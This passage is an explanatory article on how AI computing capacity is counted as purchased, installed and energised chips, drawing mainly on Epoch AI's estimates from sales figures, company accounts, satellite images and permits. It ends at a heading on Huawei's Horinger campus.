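# Purchased, installed and energised AI chips as three measures of computing capacity

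## What it means to count AI chips as purchased, installed or energised

AI computing capacity is the amount of calculation that a company's or a country's AI chips can perform. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. Developers need chips to train AI models and run them for users, so forecasters, investors and governments try to count these chips.

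Purchased chips are those a firm has bought, installed chips are those that technicians have mounted in finished buildings, and energised chips are those with enough electricity and cooling to run. A firm that is building quickly may own far more chips than it can switch on.

### From the order to the first job

Buyers of the B300, a recent Nvidia GPU, usually order it as part of a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet (or "rack") that holds 72 of these GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. The manufacturer builds the rack, ships it and records a sale. If the data centre has a place ready, technicians move the rack in and cable it to the other racks. If not, the rack goes into storage, and its GPUs sit unused even though somebody has paid for them.

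The rack then needs power. *From Chips to Grids*, by the European think tank interface, traces the route from the grid to the chip. Electricity comes in on the utility's high-voltage line and passes through transformers and switchgear. Backup units smooth out disturbances, distribution units share the current among the servers, and regulators lower the voltage for the chip. If a transformer is missing, the GPUs that depend on it get no power, even if the hall looks complete.

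Even with live power, the same rack cannot run without coolant. Supermicro (2026), which sells a version of the GB300 NVL72, lists an operating power of 132 to 140 kilowatts per rack. Air cannot remove that much heat; interface cites tests in which air cooling failed above roughly 41 kilowatts. Lenovo, another seller, says about 90% of the heat leaves its version through liquid.

Testing is the last step before AI chips are handed over to a customer. In the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, the chief executive divided each build-out into five phases: power, cooling, networking, servers, and the software that distributes the work. According to Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q1 FY 2026*, the company begins to book revenue only when it has deployed the chips, tested them and handed them over to the customer, who can then start a job.

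CoreWeave's list puts power and cooling before servers, which is the order when things go to plan. A building with power and cooling in place, ready to receive servers, is called a warm shell. A rack that arrives at a warm shell can skip storage, but one that arrives before the building is ready has to wait. This lengthens the deployment lag, the time between the recorded sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group's guide to its estimates for AI data centres, usually assumes a lag of one quarter. For OpenAI's chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters.

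### Nominal, installed and energised compute

Nominal compute is the computing power of all chips purchased, including those in storage and those not running. Installed compute is the computing power of chips racked and connected in a finished data centre. Energised compute is the computing power of installed chips that have enough power and cooling to run.

Announced capacity, the stage before purchase, is the chips, money or gigawatts that a company or government says it will deploy. Nobody may have bought or built anything yet, and the figures can span a wide range. State of AI's *Compute Index*, a tracker of large chip deployments, lists 18,000 GB300 chips for the Saudi company HUMAIN in a first phase and "up to 600,000" beyond it.

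Utilisation, at the other end of the chain, is the share of an energised chip's theoretical output that goes into useful work. A chip that is waiting for data or has no job still counts as energised.

At any moment, an owner's energised compute cannot exceed its installed compute, which cannot exceed its nominal compute. The number of energised chips is the smaller of the number in the racks and the number that the available power and cooling can support. A site may therefore be short of either power or chips. If it is short of chips, another megawatt of power adds no computing capacity.

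The ordering of the three measures does not hold when one firm owns the chips and another uses them. Epoch AI points out that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. By its own figures, OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but it would have had almost no capacity if measured by purchases. Anyone who adds OpenAI's chips to Microsoft's or Oracle's will count many of them twice.

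### "Capacity", "online" and "operational"

"Purchased", "installed" and "energised" are not industry-standard terms. Companies and regulators use their own terms, and the same word often covers several stages.

CoreWeave reports both contracted power, which it has secured by agreement, and active power, which is already available to its running equipment. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* puts them at about 3.1 gigawatts and just over 0.85 gigawatts at the end of 2025. By the middle of 2026 they had risen to about 3.7 and 1.5 gigawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave reports $2.58 billion Q2 2026 revenue amid infrastructure expansion*. A journalist could fairly describe either figure as the company's capacity, though at the end of 2025 the first was more than three times the second. The word "online" is no more precise, since CoreWeave executives used it on the earnings call to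 describe power, a building site and customer contracts.

European law draws a distinction close to the one between installed and energised compute, but its labels are confusing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of larger data centres to report to a European database. It defines "installed information technology power demand" as the total nominal demand, or power rating, of the equipment already in the computer rooms, which excludes chips in a warehouse. The "rated information technology load" is the most that the building's power distribution and cooling can support at the desired level of service. Operators that cannot determine the installed figure may report the rated one if they say so, and a careless reader of the database could add the two kinds of figure together.

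The term "operational" causes the most confusion. Under the European Commission's rules, a data centre enters into operation in the month it starts to provide computing services, so a small part of the building could be enough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses "operational capacity" to mean the power that a site can already draw. Teslarati reported that in January 2026 Elon Musk described Colossus 2, his AI company's data centre in Memphis, as operational and as the first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates 239 megawatts for the computing equipment in that month, rising to 490 in April and 946 in June. Part of the site was certainly running in January, but at well below a gigawatt.

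### Units of computing and of power

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. The usual measure is operations per second, meaning the additions and multiplications a chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. That peak depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, so comparisons need a common format. Epoch AI uses 8 bits, which it believes is the format used in most of the largest training runs.

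The unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100, a previous-generation GPU that can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. The number of H100-equivalents (H100e) in a set of chips is the set's total peak 8-bit operations per second divided by that figure. Epoch AI counts a chip from a GB200 rack, the model just before the GB300, as 2.53 H100e. Because H100e measures only peak arithmetic, two fleets with the same H100e can differ in memory or networking, and one may be better for training a large model.

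Two industry conventions can each make a count wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure but that most work cannot use, so Epoch AI halves the advertised figure. A GB200 is strictly a module with two GPUs, but people who refer to 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

The other common measure is power, which is counted at three levels, each including the one before. Server power is what the machines that hold the AI chips can draw. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, mainly network switches and storage. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical system.

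Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a site's total facility power capacity to its IT power capacity. Ordinary PUE is the same ratio calculated from the energy used over a period, and it tends to be a little lower because cooling needs the most power on the hottest days. Google reported an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence about a site. Its sample record for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, lists 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts of facility power, a ratio of 1.4.

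All of these are capacities. Average consumption at the sites Epoch AI tracks is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, so an estimate of a data centre's size based on its electricity bill will be lower than one based on its equipment list.

Companies often don't say which kind of megawatt their published figures refer to. OpenAI has not specified what its 1.9 gigawatts covers. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the company meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant power for the whole facility, which would imply that OpenAI has surprisingly few chips. SpaceX, which now owns Colossus 2, used the term "compute power" in a stock-market filing, and Epoch AI concluded from the chip numbers that the company meant server power.

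### From chips to megawatts and dollars

Two formulas in Epoch AI's *Methodology* connect these quantities:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The factor of 1.14 accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. It is based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 rack. The figure is uncertain, and Epoch AI uses a range of about 1.00 to 1.35 in its model of OpenAI's chips.

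The first cluster at Colossus 2 shows how the formulas work. SpaceX put it at about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 megawatts, or 1.91 kilowatts of server power per chip. Multiplying the 210 megawatts by 1.14 gives the 239 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI lists. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility would need about 335 megawatts. Figures of 210 and 335 megawatts may therefore refer to the same chips.

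Spending can also be converted into power capacity, though more roughly. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. The total is nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, since part of each gigawatt goes to cooling and other overheads. An investment of $10 billion would pay for about 260 megawatts of IT power, or 330 megawatts of facility power, if the firm spent all of it on a complete data centre. Epoch AI applies the same price to every chip type and every year, but says that real costs vary significantly with the hardware, negotiated discounts and the local labour market.

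### One purchase of 100,000 chips

Suppose a firm buys 100,000 B300 chips and each needs about 1.85 kilowatts at server level. That figure is towards the low end of the range in the data sheets. Supermicro lists 132 to 140 kilowatts per 72-GPU rack, or 1.83 to 1.94 kilowatts per GPU, and Lenovo's design figure of 135 kilowatts per rack gives 1.88.

The servers then need 185 megawatts, and all the computing equipment together needs 185 × 1.14, or about 211 megawatts of IT power. At Epoch AI's prices, the complete project costs about $8 billion. So far, the firm's site has racks for only 80,000 of the chips, and all the racks are filled. The site's working power and cooling systems can support 120 megawatts of IT power. Each chip accounts for 1.85 × 1.14, or 2.11 kilowatts, so about 57,000 chips can run.

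| Count | Chips | IT power needed | H100e | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100,000 | 211 MW | 253,000 | How much computing power has the firm bought? |
| Installed | 80,000 | 169 MW | 202,000 | How much could run here if power and cooling were no limit? |
| Energised | 57,000 | 120 MW | 144,000 | How much can the firm run today? |

All three rows are true on the same day. A supplier's sales ledger would show the first figure, the number of chips purchased. An inspector counting the racks in the halls would arrive at the second, the number installed. An engineer scheduling a training run for next week can use only the third, the number energised.

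The gaps also have different remedies. To run the 23,000 chips that are in racks but have no power, the firm needs another 49 megawatts of IT power, or about 68 megawatts for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. The 20,000 chips in storage need floor space and network connections as well as power. Together, the 43,000 idle chips and their share of servers and switches account for about $2.4 billion of equipment.

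The first two rows are counts of objects, but the third is partly a calculation. If each chip uses 1.94 kilowatts instead of 1.85, the same 120 megawatts support about 54,000 chips. With Epoch AI's lowest and highest values for the 1.14 factor, the number ranges from 48,000 to 65,000. Lenovo warns that its rack can peak at 155 kilowatts, and a cautious operator who reserved that much for every rack would switch on only about 49,000 chips.

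## Estimating purchased chips from sales records and company accounts

Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they have sold, but they do publish their revenue. Epoch AI works backwards from revenue to the number of chips sold, which gives an estimate of nominal compute.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

For each Nvidia model and each quarter, the calculation is:

Chips sold = hardware revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price per chip

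Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into networking and "compute". Compute revenue was $111 billion between February and October 2025. Epoch AI subtracts 1 to 5% for software and cloud services to estimate hardware revenue.

The breakdown of sales by chip model comes mostly from executives' remarks to investors. For the quarter that ended in January 2025, they reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. In the next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue.

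The price is harder to estimate, because Nvidia sells some GPUs on their own and others inside complete servers. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts a GB200 rack at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Some of that money goes to Nvidia's networking business and some to the companies that assemble the racks. Epoch AI therefore estimates $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU, and widens the range to $33,000 to $42,000 to be safe. It calls this widening "somewhat unprincipled".

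A January 2026 snapshot of Epoch AI's data lists 541,000 B300 chips for the third quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000. At $43,000 each, these chips would have brought in $23.3 billion. At the ends of the assumed price range, the same revenue would correspond to 612,000 chips at $38,000 each or 475,000 at $49,000. Most of the uncertainty about the number of chips therefore comes from the price. At 2.53 H100e per chip, the central estimate equals 1.37 million H100e.

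Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided a rare check on the method. He said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell GPUs, not counting China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two halves of each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The totals differ by only 2%, but the model has too few Blackwells, which are the more powerful chips. Its total in H100e is therefore 7% lower, at 10.7 million compared with about 11.6 million from Huang's figures. Part of this gap may come from sales of cheaper Blackwell variants, which are also less powerful, so the true shortfall in computing power may be smaller.

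### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys the finished chips from the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, roughly 65% of it from custom processors. If Google accounted for 90% of the custom processor revenue, it spent about $12 billion.

Nobody publishes a price for a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates what each version costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit: price = cost ÷ (1 − margin). With a margin of around 60%, the TPU v7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make and Google about $12,000 to buy. Another research firm puts the price at $8,000, at which the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

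Epoch AI's largest known error was in its estimate of Amazon's chips. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, partly by extrapolating from two data-centre campuses that serve Anthropic. A month later, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI adopted the lower number, which reduced its estimate by about 0.7 million H100e. Amazon's figure is ambiguous because "landed" could mean delivered or already running.

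AMD combines revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors in its accounts. It has said that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters Epoch AI has to guess their share of the combined revenue. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI puts the share at 25 to 40%, or $0.8 to $1.3 billion.

There is no revenue model for Huawei, only analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from about 300,000 to 653,000 units of its 910C chip. Epoch AI uses 600,000, plus 200,000 of the older 910B, and arrives at 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each chip, or about 390,000 H100e, which is below the interval's lower end.

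These weak spots matter less because Nvidia is so much larger than the other vendors. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025, out of about 4.5 million for the five vendors. Google shipped 976,000, while AMD, Amazon and Huawei each shipped less than 230,000, which is smaller than a 10% error in the Nvidia estimate.

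### The total at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier total of just over 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that total to 8 January 2026, when the Nvidia data still stopped in October.

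Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, it doubles every seven months, with an interval of six to eight. If the accumulated stock grew at the same rate, it would have passed 40 million H100e around the end of July 2026.

The 20 million figure is a round number, given without a range. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for individual chips and quarters where it can, and most of them span a factor of about two. Adding many such estimates makes the total more reliable only to the extent that their errors are independent. If the assumed price of a Blackwell chip is too high, the estimate of Blackwell sales is too low in every quarter, and the errors add up.

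### Assigning chips to their owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Chips designed by Google or Amazon are easy to assign to an owner, since through 2025 the two companies apparently kept ownership of them all and rented them out. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud providers, a group that excludes Meta, accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue between companies using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital expenditure. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of the revenue in 2025, Meta about 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7 to 8%.

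Epoch AI used this comparison to estimate Meta's share. Analysts had put the share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed there, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025, even though AI spending was driving that expenditure up. Epoch AI considered this unlikely, so it raised the share.

A share of revenue also has to become a share of chips. Hyperscalers pay less per chip than other buyers, so they get more chips for the same money. If they make up a fraction h of the market and receive a discount d, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is:

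(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and d between 5 and 10%, hyperscalers get 3 to 6% more chips than their revenue share implies.

For two owners, Epoch AI starts with operating data centres instead of sales. It counts the chips at the Memphis sites of SpaceX's AI business, mostly from the date they come online, which probably leaves out some that the company had bought but not yet turned on. For CoreWeave, it converts 850 megawatts of active power into 781,000 H100e, then adds chips that were probably waiting for power, for a total of 852,000. The implied idle share, about 8% of CoreWeave's computing capacity, is based on an assumed wait of about five weeks, not a count of idle chips.

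### From chips sold to chips running

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much of the world's stock was in operation by assuming a delay between a chip's sale and its first use. If the delay is one quarter for every chip, the chips running at the end of December are those that vendors had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. A delay of two quarters gives about 12 million.

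The choice of lag also affects estimates of who uses the world's compute. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI lab add up to about 6.1 million H100e.

| Assumed lag | Chips sold by | Running at end of 2025 | Sold but not running | The five labs' share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
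| None | End of December | 20 million H100e | 0 | 31% |
| One quarter | End of September | 16 million H100e | 4 million H100e | 38% |
| Two quarters | End of June | 12 million H100e | 8 million H100e | 51% |

The last column exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a longer lag would also lower the estimates for the labs at Google and Meta.

A wait of a few months has a large effect because the stock is growing fast. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and every chip waits L years before it starts running, the share that is running is g⁻ᴸ. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and with g = 3 the formula gives 76% for a wait of one quarter and 58% for two, close to the 80% and 60% in the table. Epoch AI similarly estimates that 74% of Meta's own chips were in operation at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 62 to 91%.

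This method cannot distinguish installed compute from energised compute. It counts both a chip in a crate and an unpowered chip in a rack as "not running".

### How long chips wait

Most of the evidence on the lag comes from CoreWeave. In May 2025 it disclosed that installation takes about three months, measured from the delivery of its hardware to the first revenue from it. The timing of new products supports this. CoreWeave offered the GB200 rack to customers in February 2025, about a quarter after Nvidia's first substantial revenue from the B200, and deployed the GB300 in July, about a quarter after sales of the B300 began.

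By late 2025, CoreWeave was saying that it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwell chips "within weeks of receiving access to the requisite data center infrastructure", as quoted by Epoch AI. This wait is counted from when the building was ready, a different starting point from the one in the earlier statement. Chips that arrived before the building was ready could have waited much longer, so the lag from delivery may have shrunk less than the two statements suggest.

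Epoch AI shortens the lag it assumes for CoreWeave from one quarter in early 2025 to 0.4 quarters at the end of the year. Its other reason is that buying a full quarter's chips in advance, at $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU, would leave billions of dollars of equipment earning nothing. This is a good reason for a company to avoid buying early, but a company whose building is late may have to hold chips it can't yet use, as the reports of stored hardware at Microsoft and Amazon suggest.

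The trade publication BTW Media reports that Microsoft also cut the time from a GPU's arrival to its first use by nearly 50% in its largest regions during the year to June 2026. Microsoft calls this the "dock-to-live" time but did not say how long it was, so the fall could have been from about twelve weeks to six or from about four to two.

Both companies start counting no earlier than delivery to the data-centre operator, but the sales record starts earlier because Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its direct customer, often a server builder. In its latest financial year, around 20% of Nvidia's revenue came from customers based in Taiwan, and it attributed 76% of their data-centre purchases to end customers in the United States and Europe. After the sale, those chips still had to be built into servers and shipped to their owners. A lag of a few weeks therefore looks too short for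 the industry as a whole, even if some operators now install chips that quickly.

Problems with a new product can delay installation for all its buyers. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months after cloud companies had received the servers. Epoch AI argues that if such delays persisted, sales would fall, because customers would eventually stop buying chips they could not use. Strong sales today are therefore some evidence that installation was not severely blocked in the recent past. They are weaker evidence about the present, because customers may stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply.

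Using a single lag for all chips is also misleading when some wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips spend a year in storage and the rest start almost at once. If the stock of purchased chips triples each year, 56% of it is running at any time. Applying a one-year lag to every chip would give only 33%.

### What company accounts can reveal

Company accounts separate equipment that is ready for use from equipment that is not. The cost of equipment that is not ready usually goes under "construction in progress" or "assets not yet in service", and the company does not start to depreciate the equipment until it is ready. If that balance rises much faster than the value of equipment in use, the company may be accumulating chips that it has not yet put into use.

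The balance of assets not yet in use can include half-built halls and transformers as well as servers. At companies that build many of their own data centres, such as Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, a rise in this balance may only reflect more construction. Oracle's balance would be easier to interpret because it has told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital expenditure goes on equipment, while leases cover the land, buildings and power. A large balance at Oracle would therefore be more likely to consist of computing equipment, though some of it could be a few days from use.

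Infrequent reporting is another limitation. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft and Meta are the only hyperscalers that break down their physical assets every quarter; the others do so once a year. Chips that arrive after one annual report and are put into use before the next will never appear as unused, even if they sit idle for eight months.

Microsoft's quarterly breakdown has a different gap, with no category for assets under construction. Epoch AI lists five categories in it: land, buildings, improvements to leased property, computing equipment, and furniture. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft added $68 billion of physical assets, 57% of it computing equipment. At Epoch AI's price of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, that equipment would provide about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power if it were all for AI, which it probably was not. The figure is close to a count of purchases.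 It includes equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for, and does not show how much was running.

When a company reports depreciation separately for chips, it is a better guide to how many are in use. SpaceX's depreciation of GPUs rose by $1.67 billion in 2025. If the chips last six years, the accounting life that Epoch AI uses for SpaceX's data centre, that increase equals a year's depreciation on about $10 billion of chips. But depreciation starts when the company judges a chip ready for use, and a chip in a finished rack may qualify before it has enough power.

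Leases that have not started cover buildings that companies expect to occupy, but they are sometimes mistaken for capacity. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' commitments to future data-centre leases at more than $700 billion. BTW Media later reported $329.1 billion for Microsoft alone, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier. These sums indicate how much space the companies want, but not whether they already have chips to put in it.

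An accounting change can also alter a company's reported capital expenditure without any change in construction. Microsoft decided to spread the cost of its data centres over 25 years instead of 15, starting in July 2026. BTW Media explains that more of Microsoft's leases will now fall outside its definition of capital expenditure, which lowers the expected figure for 2026 to about $175 billion. Microsoft said its investment plans had not changed. An analyst who uses capital expenditure to estimate chip purchases would need to correct for this.

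### What sales counts miss

Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Epoch AI excludes this stock because Nvidia had not yet sold or delivered it, but counts chips in a customer's warehouse.

Resale and smuggling do not change the world total, but they make sales records less accurate about who holds the chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, a range wide enough to make any count of chips in China uncertain. A gap between purchases and installations can be a sign of such diversion. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia, which raised the suspicion that the rest had gone to China.

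Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired. This hardly matters yet for old chips, because the sales it records for 2022 come to about 280,000 H100e, and scrapping all of them would reduce the 20 million by only 1.4%. Early failures among newer chips would matter more, because there are so many newer chips, and the effect of retirements will grow if sales slow.

Epoch AI leaves out some chips because nobody has good figures for them. These are Amazon's Trainium3, which went on general sale in December 2025, as well as the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves and those of several smaller firms. Epoch AI believes the vendors it does not cover probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It also excludes gaming GPUs, although some people use them for AI.

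## Estimating installed capacity from satellite images and permits

Sales records can show roughly how many chips exist, but not whether their owners have anywhere to run them. Epoch AI therefore also keeps a database of large AI data centres, using satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how much computing equipment each site can support and when it started running.

### Finding and dating a site

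From above, an AI data centre looks like a warehouse or a factory, but three features together distinguish it. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along its sides. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States a substation usually looks like a grey slab covered with electrical equipment, while in China it is often indoors, with only the cables visible.

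The search usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a permit. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts looked through images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the site as Amazon's because the buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts find other sites by chance. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

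Epoch AI follows construction using free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which pass over a site every few days. Each pixel covers about ten metres, which is enough to show when land was cleared or a roof was finished if clouds don't block the view. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and Epoch AI has far fewer of these. It lists seven commercial images of Horinger, a Huawei campus in China, from nearly three years of construction.

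### Reading the permits

Backup diesel generators pollute the air when they run, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit. The permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough to power the whole site, in which case the generators' total capacity is a rough estimate of the site's peak power. Epoch AI warns that some sites, especially the largest new ones, have much less backup. Permit applications can also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

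All of this describes a plan, which the builder may or may not keep to. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a dated record of the Texas campus where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips, includes an example of each outcome. A state filing gave 24 December 2025 as the completion date for the interior of Building 2, and by mid-January the building looked as finished as its neighbour. Another filing listed Building 4 as due by March 2026, but the building was not fully operational that month.

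A builder may also install more than the permit allows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of Colossus 1, the older of Elon Musk's two data centres in Memphis. His company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

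### From cooling fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that computing equipment uses turns into heat, so a building can run only as much equipment as its cooling units can keep cool. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on things visible from above: its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

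IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the units also have to remove.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of cooling for every 3 gallons per minute, that is 211.7 megawatts, within 1% of the estimate. Both figures refer to cooling, so the IT power must be somewhat lower. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google, it would be between 175 and 210 megawatts.

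Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was nearly exact in both. But according to the product specifications, a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another estimate of a site's power, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's results ranged from 77 to 118% of that estimate. Epoch AI had already used these estimates to adjust the model, so the comparison is not an independent test.

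A further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, the true figure should be between 71 and 140 megawatts four times out of five.

Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the first building at 369 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter as much. The analysts noticed the problem because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they could more easily have missed an error of 50%.

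The model does not apply to some buildings. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence where it can. For the Abilene campus, it had six estimates of total facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it chose 147. In September 2026, Oracle said that six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, had been handed over to the customer. That is 103 megawatts per building, or 144 megawatts of total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate, but Crusoe, the campus's developer, had already published the 103-megawatt figure, so Oracle's statement supports Crusoe's number more than it tests the cooling model.

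### From megawatts to chips

The analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the server power per chip and by the factor of 1.14 for other equipment. Often no document is available that lists the type of chip in a building, so Epoch AI infers it from the owner and the date, using its estimates of what each company had bought one quarter earlier. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building in operation by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s, and that a Google building running in early 2026 contains a mix of two TPU versions. For Fairwater's first building, 369 megawatts at about 2.1 kilowatts per B200 gives about 176,000 chips, or 446,000 H100e.

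Misidentifying a site's chips can cause as large an error in its estimated computing capacity as misjudging its power. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any site in Epoch AI's database, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts but 36% more computing capacity, because its Nvidia chips perform more operations per watt than Amazon's.

The calculation gives the number of chips the building could run if full. This equals installed compute only if the owner has filled the racks, which satellite images cannot show through a roof. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images taken before the roof goes on may reveal how many rows of racks the builder has planned, though those rows could still be empty.

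### Telling a finished building from a running one

An unfinished site is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to tell whether a building that looks complete has started running. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* lists OpenAI's planned campus in New Mexico at zero megawatts because in June 2026 analysts saw earthworks and some structural work there, but no completed roofs or active cooling.

At Fairwater, the first building's cooling equipment and backup generators all looked complete on 26 September 2025, although construction continued around the building. By late January 2026 the whole building looked finished. Epoch AI dates its first operation to 16 April, based on a post by Microsoft. Anyone relying on the cooling equipment alone would have counted 446,000 H100e almost seven months too early.

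Even April may be too early a date for the full capacity. According to Baxtel, a data-centre directory, Microsoft's chief executive said that month that the campus was going live, but it was unclear at the time whether all of it was running. Microsoft called it "fully operational" only later.

Epoch AI made a similar mistake at Abilene, where its database showed about twice the site's real capacity for three weeks. The database listed Buildings 3 and 4 as starting on 1 April 2026, but Oracle wrote on 22 April that 200 megawatts were operational there, only enough for Buildings 1 and 2. Epoch AI then moved the date to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

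An image from 24 March had shown two new buildings that looked complete but had fewer cars next to them than the two older ones. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the new buildings were still starting up. The Federation of American Scientists gives parked vehicles less weight, since they only show that staff are probably on site. The arrangement of the vehicles may be more useful than their number. Epoch AI treats neat rows of parked cars as a sign that a building is in use, and trucks and construction equipment as a sign that it isn't.

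Part of the estimate for Abilene still depends on this kind of judgement. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly like Building 3 had in September 2025, when Epoch AI expected Building 3 to start operating seven months later. Epoch AI therefore counted Buildings 7 and 8 as operational from 1 November, although Oracle had given no date for them. These two buildings account for a quarter of the site's estimated 1.02 million H100e.

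Satellite images also don't always show whether a building is used for AI. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had included six buildings that, according to an industry expert, did not contain the AI chips Epoch had assumed. Removing them lowered the estimate of the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

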